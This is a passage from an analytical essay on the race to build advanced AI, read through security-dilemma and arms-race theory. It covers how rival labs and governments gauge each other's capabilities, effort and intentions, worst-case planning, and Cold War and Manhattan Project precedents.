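Two Hawks hold back, since each now knows that the other is not one of those who always race. When a Hawk meets a Dove, both race. When two Doves meet, each thinks there is about a 4 percent chance that the other is lying. That is too low to make any sincere Dove race, so the fear does not spread. The share of players who race falls from 100 percent to about 40 percent, and it would approach zero if players who always race were rarer still. But if being first brought a large enough advantage, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and talk would be useless.

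### Spiral or deterrence

When a rival arms, the spiral model and the deterrence model imply opposite responses. In the spiral model the rival is afraid, so threats make it arm faster and reassurance slows it down. In the deterrence model it is ambitious, so restraint invites it to take more and only strength will stop it. Baliga and Sjöström recall that during the Cold War the spiral model led to advice that the United States be friendly to the Soviet Union, and the deterrence model to advice that it be tough. Their own model can't show which is right, because it assumes that mutual distrust causes the trouble.

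The two models assume different payoffs for the rival, and its behavior doesn't reveal which are right, because a frightened state and a greedy one both buy weapons. British policy toward Germany shows the danger of guessing wrong. In 1912 Churchill proposed that both countries stop building battleships for a year, but Germany refused and the race went on. In 1935 Britain tried again and reached an agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. Hitler signed it without intending to keep it. Jervis thinks the British overapplied the lesson of 1914 and treated an aggressor as an insecure defender of what he already had.

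Supporters of either model can also explain away evidence for the other. If a rival becomes more hostile after tough treatment, a believer in deterrence can say that the rival was hostile all along. If a rival becomes more hostile after kind treatment, a believer in the spiral can say that the treatment was not kind enough.

In a later model, Baliga and Sjöström (2019, *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*) found that one side's aggression provokes the other's if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, aggression makes the other side back down. By this test, deterrence should work against open war between nuclear powers, because such a war would be so destructive. Stealing a rival's models or sabotaging its data centers seems more likely to start a spiral of aggression, at least for a government that believes being first brings a large advantage.

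### Objections

Some theorists doubt that uncertainty alone can set true security seekers against each other. If two players knew they were in a stag hunt, they could agree to hold back. Jervis explained the spiral as a kind of mistake, because leaders often don't understand the dilemma. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled the spiral in 1997 without assuming that leaders make this mistake. In his model, some states are greedy and the rest only want security, and no state can be sure which kind it faces. As Baliga and Sjöström point out, security seekers in that model have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

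They answer that Kydd's states come in distinct kinds, with nothing in between. If some states are almost greedy, doubt can spread from them to everyone else. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether there is a gap between the greedy players and the most nervous of the others. There is probably no such gap among AI developers. A company with impatient investors might not want to race if its rivals didn't, but it would need very little suspicion of them to start.

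Another objection is that nobody can measure the balance between offense and defense, as Jervis largely admits. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap missiles had restored the advantage of defense, but on a second look they were no longer sure. Relying instead on what leaders believed about the balance avoids this problem, but the theory explains nothing if the only sign that leaders believed offense had the advantage is that they raced. It needs separate evidence of their beliefs, such as war plans or private letters, and for AI most of that evidence is still secret.

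Jervis himself raised the most damaging doubts. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001), he set out what the archives should show if it had been one. Both sides should have been preoccupied with defending themselves, regretted the conflict, and welcomed ways to calm it. The main obstacle to a settlement should have been each side's fear of being exploited rather than the disputes themselves. Much of the conflict should also have disappeared if each side had been able to read the other's files.

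The files did not support this. Soviet leaders thought that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so they never aimed to preserve the status quo. Stalin also needed foreign enemies to justify his rule at home. The Americans would gladly have kept the status quo, but they didn't believe it could last, and in the name of safety they tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Jervis concluded that the root of the conflict was "at best" a clash of social systems. He still found a security dilemma within the larger conflict, especially in the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments more than hope of gain.

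Reassurance may fail even when both sides are defensive. Jervis calls a dilemma "deep" if the two sides would accept mutual security but can't reach it, for example because each feels safe only when it is stronger than the other, or because each feels threatened by the other's mere existence. In a deep dilemma, the two sides have not missed an opportunity for mutual security, because none was available. This is troubling for AI because only one side can hold the lead, however defensive its reasons for wanting it. If two governments each needed to be ahead, better information would not help them.

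Jervis also found that fear could make leaders careful. During the Cuban missile crisis, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev pressed the other as hard as he could have, because the consequences of failing to agree were too terrible to risk. AI developers might show similar restraint if they came to fear losing control of their systems as much as those leaders feared nuclear war.

### From states to companies

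Companies, unlike states, have a government above them that can end a security dilemma among them. Laws and courts alone don't prevent one, though. In a bank run, Baliga and Sjöström's other example, depositors all live under the same law but withdraw their money only because they fear that the others will. But a government can make waiting less risky. Jervis describes a proposal from the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country. It would have encouraged them to stay, because nobody would have needed to be among the first to leave. A government could similarly reserve public contracts for AI companies that kept to a safe pace.

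Companies are also easier to destroy than states. Jervis thinks international life is less brutal than it might be because states are so hard to destroy, and he quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation". A company that falls a year behind may lose its best researchers and its investors and never recover, so it has more reason than most states to react to the first sign of trouble. On the other hand, a company's failure does less harm than a state's, because its employees can find other jobs.

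Companies often intend the harm they do each other. A country that builds a wall may not want its neighbor to be less safe, but a company that releases a better product does want its competitor's customers. That is ordinary competition, even if the people involved are frightened. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes an attempt to model this competition together with the security dilemma, by combining the dilemma with the uncertainty and first-mover advantage of a patent race.

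The security dilemma best fits AI companies when they fear each other's carelessness. A company may believe that its rivals would build superintelligence recklessly, and hurry so that somebody careful gets there first. If the rivals believe the same about it, they see a reckless competitor speeding up, and they speed up too. Each company's precaution then endangers the others, as happens between states. But companies, unlike states, could ask for a law that slowed them all, and those that feared their rivals' recklessness would have strong reason to.

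## Opacity: what rivals cannot see of each other's AI

Opacity is a rival's inability to observe a developer's capabilities, effort or intentions. Capabilities are what the developer's systems can do now. Effort is the people, chips and money going into its next systems. Intentions include whether the developer would stop if the others did, and what it would do with a lead.

To estimate the probability that a rival is racing in the stag hunt, a government mostly needs to know how much effort the rival is making. The loss from holding back while the rival races also depends on the rival's intentions, since a lead is less dangerous if its holder won't abuse it. So a government could know exactly how good its rival's models are and still have reason to race, because it may not know the rival's effort or intentions.

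### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can test released models and download the open-weight ones. They can also see some of the effort, because chip makers report their sales, satellites can photograph data centers, and the owners of those centers have to ask power companies for connections. Researchers also publish papers, though the leading American companies now reveal little about how they train their best models.

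A company's unreleased models are much harder to judge. Anthropic gave a rare look at its own in December 2026, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) was a reply to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). In that piece, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's figures two weeks earlier, although he knew that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

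Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to a Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the September model scored 181.8 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and the November model scored 186.3. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, scored 179.4. A rival who tested Anthropic's best product that month would therefore have seen a weaker model than the one the company had in September.

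Even a company's own figures can mislead. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 on the same capability index, against o3's 149. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Outsiders had no figures showing this until late November. But 凤凰网 reports that METR, the evaluation group that published the analysis, found no matching acceleration in the capability index, so it is unclear how much rivals had missed.

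Outsiders also can't see how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't reveal this. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026 trying to find out, with more access than any outsider had had before. According to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's report, Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR on much that they can't check. A secret government program would be even harder to assess, since it would have no customers or investors to inform.

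### How far behind is China?

Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so researchers often estimate how far China is behind the United States by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The gap between open and closed models is not the same as the gap between the two countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

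That comparison comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which counts the days since the public could first use a closed model that scored at least as high as a given open-weight model on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese leader, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grew because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model, not because any lab had lost ground.

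The research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap between open-weight and closed models at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it reported an average of four months since January. The gap in hacking was wider. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, found that the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, scored where closed models had stood more than half a year before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on the hacking tests of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The hacking gap was therefore narrowing by AISI's measure, while the general gap was widening by Epoch AI's.

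*How far behind are open models?* reports the longest measured gap. Across 17 sets of tests, it finds that open-weight models are four to six months behind when the test questions are public and eight to ten months behind when they are private. Amodei thinks American companies usually lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки*. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China might be three to six months behind.

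| Estimate | Gap in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 | General ability, on a single day |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 | General ability, averaged since January |
| AISI, 2026 | 4 to 7 | Hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Hacking |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6, or 8 to 10 | Public tests, or private tests |
| Amodei, in Fraza, November 2026 | At most 6 to 12 | American and Chinese models, in his judgment |

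Part of the disagreement is about which skill to measure, and part comes from the tests. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test, which makes the model look better than it is. If Chinese developers do this more than American ones, the private tests give a more accurate comparison.

The choice of dates matters as much. All the measured estimates compare models that outsiders can use, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Counting from when a company had a model instead of when it released the model would lengthen the American lead by about that much, but also shorten it by however long Chinese companies hold back their models, which nobody outside China can tell.

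Finally, it is hard to tell from a difference in scores how far ahead in time one model is. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that when the testing firm Vals had models break into simulated company networks, a DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks and a restricted OpenAI model completed 81 percent. In the harder of two scenarios, the DeepSeek model completed 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model completed 27. These results could be described as either a close race or a comfortable lead.

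Every estimate is in months rather than years, though, so I wouldn't read the spread as ignorance. A planner who needs only that much precision already has it.

### Counting chips

Outsiders usually judge effort by counting chips, on the theory that the best models need enormous training runs. Kaplan's post weakens this theory. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan says better algorithms have lately improved capabilities more than extra computing power has. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run.

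Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 chips. At the same rate, a run of 10^26 would take 20,000, or 4 percent of the number he thought OpenAI had at the start of 2025. A country could hide 20,000 chips, or pass them off as an ordinary cloud business, far more easily than 200,000.

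On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news really bad for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, but he also cut his estimate of the chips behind one family of Claude models from 50,000 to 25,000.

Chip counts still help in judging a rival's AI capability. Kaplan thinks computing power is perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for making training data. A country with few chips can try fewer ideas. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, a Chinese company with 20,000 chips could not match Claude unless it found or stole the same methods. But outsiders can't see a company's methods,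 and a company that stole better ones would have the same number of chips as before. American officials therefore have less reason to be reassured by China's shortage of chips.

### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and, by Epoch AI's estimate, cost one-thirtieth as much. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

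Investors might have been less surprised by R1 if they had paid attention to DeepSeek's previous model, V3, which came out in December. V3 reached 94.1 on a combined score calculated by SemiAnalysis, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 was also not unusually close to the frontier. By Raschka's method, it was 130 days behind, while Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind six months earlier.

Many people also misjudged the effort behind DeepSeek's model. They compared a cost of less than $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. DeepSeek's V3 report gave that figure for the final training run only and stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments. People who had assumed that China was far behind then concluded that it had caught up for almost nothing, although they had good evidence against both beliefs.

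People misjudged DeepSeek twice in a month even though it had published its weights and described its methods. This makes it harder to blame the race on secrecy.

### Whether anyone can know intentions

Tests and chip counts can't show what a rival wants. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2015) that great powers can't be confident about each other's present intentions, let alone future ones. Intentions exist in the minds of a few leaders, who often have reason to hide them. A state's behavior is little help, because states with very different aims often behave alike. Leaders also change their minds or lose office. Even if Beijing sincerely promised today not to seek superintelligence, Washington would still have to wonder about China's next leader, and Beijing about the next American president.

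Andrew Kydd takes the other side in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), arguing that a state can reveal its motives through costly signals, which are actions that a security seeker would be willing to take but a greedy state usually would not. Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops is the sort of action he means. Glaser also holds that other states can learn something about a state's motives from its military choices, especially if it passes up weapons that would be useful for attack.

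Kydd and Rosato may both be right. Suppose a government thinks its rival is as likely to be greedy as not, and the rival then makes a concession that 80 percent of security seekers would make but only 10 percent of greedy states would. The chance that the rival is greedy falls from 50 percent to about 11 percent, so the signal has worked much as Kydd would expect. But in the stag hunt with a suspicion threshold of about 5 percent, 11 percent is still too high if a greedy rival would certainly race. The more a government fears being left behind, the closer it comes to needing certainty about its rival's intentions, which Rosato thinks it can't have.

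AI makes costly signals harder to send. Glaser's kind of signal, in which a state shows benign intent by choosing defensive over offensive weapons, works poorly where the same model serves for attack and defense. Rivals can also misread a signal, as Beijing's reply to Amodei's September essay suggests.

A signal also has to be visible. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The delay could set Anthropic back against its rivals, since he thinks the leading American companies are only a few months apart. But the blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts. Its writer still believes that something was moved, because Anthropic had also mentioned a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

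Kaplan applies similar reasoning to the numbers that companies might publish. If a limit applied to pretraining loss, a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because no customer pays for a low loss. But making its finished models look less capable would require selling a worse product or lying to auditors.

### Who gains from staying hidden

A party may also prefer that others not know what it has. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Baliga and Sjöström modeled a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse to let inspectors in. In their model, ambiguity is a substitute for the weapons, because the small power has less need to build an arsenal if the possibility that it has one might deter a rival.

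Suppose a big power would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 9 by attacking an armed one. It should hold off whenever it thinks the chance that the state is armed is above 10 percent. An unarmed state is then safe as long as the big power's estimate stays above that level, and it can keep it there only by turning inspectors away. Refusing doesn't reveal that it is unarmed, because armed states refuse too. Saddam Hussein told his American interrogators after his capture that he had kept up such doubts partly to deter Iran. His case also shows that this strategy is dangerous, since the United States invaded.

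A government that is behind in AI faces the same choice. Hints of a secret program might make its rival more cautious, or might push it to hurry and ban more chip exports. Beijing would gain from ambiguity if fear made Washington hold back. So far, though, American officials have used China's progress as a reason to go faster, so China might do better to look weak.

The leading companies keep secrets for a simpler reason, to stop competitors from copying them. They tend to hide their methods but advertise their results. A company about to sell shares has a strong reason to let people know that it has something even better in the laboratory.

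AI companies that want lighter regulation are not the only ones who gain by exaggerating how close a rival is. A chip maker can say that export controls have failed because China has nearly caught up, and people who want stricter controls can say that such a narrow lead needs protecting. Sacks gave his estimate of three to six months while arguing against strict limits on chip exports. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) observes that "China will assuredly catch us in AI" reaches more people than a more complicated account would because it is a simple story. These incentives don't make the short estimates wrong, and some of those estimates come from people with nothing to gain, but people in Washington mostly hear about the gap from people who do have something to gain.

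### Companies that can see each other

The American AI companies are a good test of whether opacity drives the race, because they know a lot about each other. Anthropic runs its own tests on rivals' released models, and scored OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2. Researchers change employers often, and California courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid them to join a competitor. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Yet these companies race each other at least as hard as the United States and China do.

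Greed would explain this, since a company that wants the market will race whether or not it can see its competitors. Fear can explain it too, but only if opacity plays a smaller part. In a stag hunt, a player who can see that the others are racing should race, and a clearer view would only make the player more certain. Seeing rivals clearly would help a fearful company stop only if another company had already stopped.

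The companies' information about each other is also mostly out of date. When OpenAI published its loss figures, it included an unreleased model from November, but Anthropic still didn't know how that model would score on tests of general ability. Two companies that agreed to slow down would have the same problem, because each might not know for months what the other had built, even if it soon knew what the other had sold.

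## Planning for the worst case

A government can never know everything about its rival, but it still has to choose a policy. It can act on its best guess about what it doesn't know, or it can plan for the worst case. Two governments with the same information can make opposite choices if they take different approaches.

### Three decision rules

Suppose a government finds racing expensive and dangerous, but would find it even worse to hold back while its rival raced. It doesn't know what the rival is doing.

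| | Rival holds back | Rival races | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | −30 | −40 | −40 | 30 |
| Hold back | 0 | −50 | −50 | 10 |

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A government can lose at most 40 by racing and as much as 50 by holding back, so a government that follows this rule races.

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, defines regret as the gap between a result and the best the government could have done if it had known what the rival was doing. A government that races while its rival holds back has a regret of 30, and one that holds back while its rival races has a regret of 10. Under the rule, the government chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, so it holds back.

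The expected value rule gives the suspicion threshold, which here is 30/40, or 75 percent. A government that thinks its rival is 20 percent likely to be racing therefore holds back, since it would lose 32 on average by racing and only 10 by holding back.

With two options and two possible rivals, the regret rule gives the same answer as expected value at even odds. Maximin gives the same answer as a suspicion threshold of zero, because the government races as long as it can't rule out that the rival is racing. It would still race if the loss from racing against a peaceful rival were 39 instead of 30, since maximin ignores that loss.

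The choice of rule matters less when being left behind is much worse than any other outcome. In the stag hunt with a threshold of about 5 percent, maximin and regret both lead to racing, and so does expected value unless the government is almost sure its rival won't race. The rules disagree most when racing is itself very harmful.

### Possibility and probability

Scholars of international relations have disagreed, often without noticing, about which rule governments follow. Realists think that states must look after their own security because nobody else will. Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, divides them into two groups. Neorealists, who follow Kenneth Waltz, assume that states respond to the mere possibility of attack. What he calls postclassical realists assume that states respond to its probability, which depends on factors such as technology and geography as well as on the balance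 of forces. He suggests that the neorealist view may rest on maximin, and he shows that it can't rest on expected value.

Neorealists defend worst-case planning on three grounds: war can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and a state can rely only on its own preparations. Brooks accepts all three but argues that they don't force a rational state to plan for the worst. Preparation is expensive, and a state that always puts arms before its economy will have less to spend on arms later. If attack is unlikely enough, a state that cares only about survival might do better to take a small risk now.

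He concludes that the worst-case assumption explains more in Waltz's theory than anarchy does. The same is probably true of the AI race. Two governments that can't see each other and have no court above them could still hold back if each thought the other was unlikely to be racing and acted on that probability.

Brooks also mentions a psychological explanation, prospect theory, which holds that people feel losses more strongly than gains and overrate rare, dramatic events. They will pay far more to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10 percent to zero than from 20 percent to 10. A government run by such people would seem to follow maximin but would in fact be using probabilities and getting them wrong. That may be why nobody Qian asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough.

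### Who decides what is plausible

Nobody can follow maximin literally, because a planner can always imagine something worse. The usual solution is to leave out possibilities that seem absurd. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, said in *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), a speech in San Francisco, that security "depends upon assuming a worst plausible case" and being able to cope with it. He thought the Soviet Union was not trying to build a first-strike capability, the power to destroy America's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. But he called the question of Soviet intentions in a sense "irrelevant", because the United States would keep up its forces either way.

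Calling a worst case plausible means judging its probability. In the 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara identified the worst Soviet threat he thought worth preparing for. The Soviets might put several accurate warheads on each of their largest missiles and also build an extensive missile defense. He described this as unlikely but possible. He wrote that more extreme threats were also possible but "so unlikely" that they called for no further action.

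So McNamara and his staff decided which dangers to ignore, based on judgments about Soviet technology and costs that outsiders could not check. Planners have to ignore some dangers, but whoever chooses which ones has a great deal of power. Someone who wants a larger program can plan for a less likely threat, and the larger program will then look merely prudent.

Planners can also go wrong by combining several cautious assumptions. In his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara tested his proposed forces against an especially bad war. He assumed that the Soviets struck first, with little warning, and that American missiles and bombers then survived, worked and got through less often than expected. He admitted that this combination was "relatively improbable". If three things each have an independent 10 percent chance of going as badly as assumed,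 the chance that all three do is one in a thousand.

According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara warned in his San Francisco speech that a heavy missile defense would lead the Soviets to build enough missiles to cancel it out. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". In the same speech he announced a missile defense designed against China.

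### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and John Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

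In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an August 1960 estimate that the State Department later published, the American intelligence agencies admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. They also had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building missiles. They based their estimate instead on what they knew of Soviet strategy and industry, and partly on how many missiles they calculated the Soviets would need to cripple America's bomber bases.

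Their forecasts differed widely. The 1961 column below also draws on the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the last two rows come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which replaced the earlier estimates that September.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1963 |
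|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| The other agencies, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |

The Army's intelligence chief complained in 1960 that his colleagues were dismissing evidence that pointed to a small Soviet force. But even he thought it prudent to assume, for planning purposes, that the Soviets had a first few missiles ready by that January.

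Better intelligence ended the dispute over the missile gap. In January 1961, according to Military Wiki, McNamara and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined photographs from the Corona spy satellites themselves. Soviet launchers were large enough to be visible, but the two men found none. The CIA (1975) later described the dispute as an information gap, which photographs, intercepted communications and secret sources closed in late 1961. Even then, the agencies claimed good coverage of only somewhat more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, so a worst-case planner could still have assumed there were missiles in the rest.

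In a much later interview, WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said there had been a gap, but "exactly the reverse" of the one people feared. As he remembered it, the United States had about 6,000 strategic warheads, most of them for bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 300. When he told reporters that the gap favored the United States, an evening paper reported that there was no missile gap, and Republicans asked, perhaps jokingly, for the election to be rerun.

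### Why the buildup continued

The American buildup continued after the missile gap disappeared, which suggests that fear of the gap was not its only cause. Days after the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, McNamara recommended a force of 900 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos and 100 mobile ones by 1967. He wrote that even under the Air Force's pessimistic forecast, the two countries would have about 850 ICBMs each in mid-1964, and the United States would be far ahead in bombers and submarines. The United States dropped the mobile missiles but still reached 1,000 Minutemen. By 1967 it also had 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

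McNamara explained the 1,000 missiles as the result of worst-case planning. He said it took five to seven years to turn an order into working missiles, and nobody could know how many the Soviets would have by then, so he planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 missiles would be enough, which McNamara attributed to planning for the most probable case. If McNamara was right, worst-case planning accounts for about 600 of the 1,000 missiles.

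But his 1961 memorandum weakens this explanation. He was expanding the Minuteman production line to more than 60 missiles a month, and he expected extra missiles to then take about 26 months to arrive. If the Soviets built faster than anyone expected, he was confident the United States would find out in time to respond. A country in that position doesn't need to buy every missile in advance. Analysts who briefed him in his first week in office had also found that the United States could keep a strong retaliatory force against threats "larger by far" than the intelligence agencies predicted, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the briefing.

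There were other motives for building a large force. The Air Force wanted 3,000 Minutemen, and the commander of its strategic forces wanted 10,000. Congress pressed McNamara to buy more. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap and would have found it awkward to order a small force. The Air Force, which would operate the new ICBMs, also gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers, though McNamara thought it had misread the data in good faith.

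The 1961 memorandum shows that some of those extra missiles would have added little to an attack on Soviet cities. The forces that the Navy and Air Force proposed would have cost about $10 billion more over five years than McNamara's. Under his pessimistic assumptions for 1967, either force would destroy 68 percent of the industrial floor space in Soviet cities. The larger one would do much better against military targets, destroying 97 percent of unprotected ICBM sites, for example, instead of 43 percent. So the case for more missiles depended on wanting to destroy Soviet forces, which would have mattered less to a planner worried only about deterring an attack.

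Fear probably explains why McNamara chose more than Kaysen's 400, and pressure from the services and Congress explains why a smaller number would have been hard to defend. We can't tell from the records how much each contributed, because a worst-case argument would have been useful to McNamara whether or not he believed it. He did admit that he had exaggerated how much damage the Soviets could tolerate and had bought a much larger force than deterrence needed.

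He also said that a Soviet leader who faced twenty American warheads for each of his own would be "scared to death" and might think it safer to fire first in a crisis. In his 1966 memorandum, he noted that the Soviets seemed to see American forces as a possible first-strike threat and were putting their new missiles in protected silos.

### When the forecasts were too low

Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, thought the missile gap was a poor example of how exaggerated fear drives an arms race, though it had become the standard one. He compared 51 predictions of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, from defense secretaries' annual statements for 1962 to 1971, with the later counts. Nearly every prediction was a range. The low end never exceeded the actual number, the middle did twice, and the high end did only nine times.

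The high predictions for ICBMs averaged only 80 percent of what the Soviets went on to deploy, although McNamara had assured Congress that the high predictions went beyond the highest figures in the intelligence estimates. For most of these years, McNamara said he planned for the worst plausible case, but the Soviets were building more missiles than that. Wohlstetter suspected that the forecasters, embarrassed by the missile gap, had overcorrected. The forecasters also assumed that the Soviets, like many Americans, would see no need for more missiles than it took to destroy a few cities.

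Even the missile gap was less of an overestimate than it seemed. Americans expected too many Soviet ICBMs but too few of the shorter-range missiles that the Soviets were quickly building to threaten Europe. Wohlstetter estimated that by 1963 the two errors roughly canceled out.

He also doubted that overestimating a threat necessarily speeds up a race. If the threat looks big enough, responding may seem pointless, and McNamara used this argument against building a heavy missile defense. Underestimating a threat can encourage a project that would have looked hopeless if people had known the truth.

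According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter wanted to undermine the SALT I arms agreement and President Nixon's policy of easing tensions with Moscow. That doesn't change his count, but the count starts after the missile gap and covers only launchers and bombers, leaving out the number and accuracy of the warheads they carried.

American worst-case planning had its largest effect on warheads. The United States stopped at 1,000 Minutemen while the Soviets went on building launchers, which does not suggest panic. But McNamara's 1966 plan was to put several warheads on each of 400 Minutemen and on the missiles of 31 submarines, partly because the Soviets might build a heavy missile defense. He wrote that he had seen no evidence that the Soviets were developing such multiple warheads, and they didn't deploy any until 1974.

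American fear of the Soviet Union then grew again. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had caught up with America's roughly 2,200 ICBM warheads and were adding about 500 a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). At that rate they would have had about 7,000 ten years later, but some intelligence projections put the figure as high as 14,000. This sense of vulnerability was a major reason for the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s, though the paper's title implies it was mistaken.

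American forecasts were therefore too high around 1960, too low for the next decade, and some were probably too high again after that. Worst-case planning does not reliably produce overestimates, because planners choose the worst case they can imagine, and what they can imagine depends on their last mistake. Opinions of Chinese AI swung in much the same way after DeepSeek released R1.

### The German bomb

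The fear that started the American atomic bomb project was a better reason for racing than the missile gap. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mostly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it moved slowly until British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war.

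In 1940, two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had already given the reasoning for building an atomic bomb. They thought no shelter could protect people from it on a large scale, so the only defense would be the threat to reply with another. They argued that Britain should therefore start at once, even if it didn't intend to attack anyone with the bomb. Their reasoning rested almost entirely on fear in the game theorist's sense. If the choice was between Hitler having the only bomb and both sides having one, all three decision rules favored building unless a German bomb was extremely unlikely, which nobody had good reason to believe in 1940.

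Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg and other physicists briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who decided that Germany couldn't build one in time to matter, and the project stayed small. The Americans kept spending, about $2 billion in all, partly because they could not see how little the Germans were doing.

As the Allied armies advanced across Europe, the US Army sent a mission, code-named Alsos, to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, went through the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German researcher, and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. In the spring of 1945 the mission found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction, in a cave at Haigerloch.

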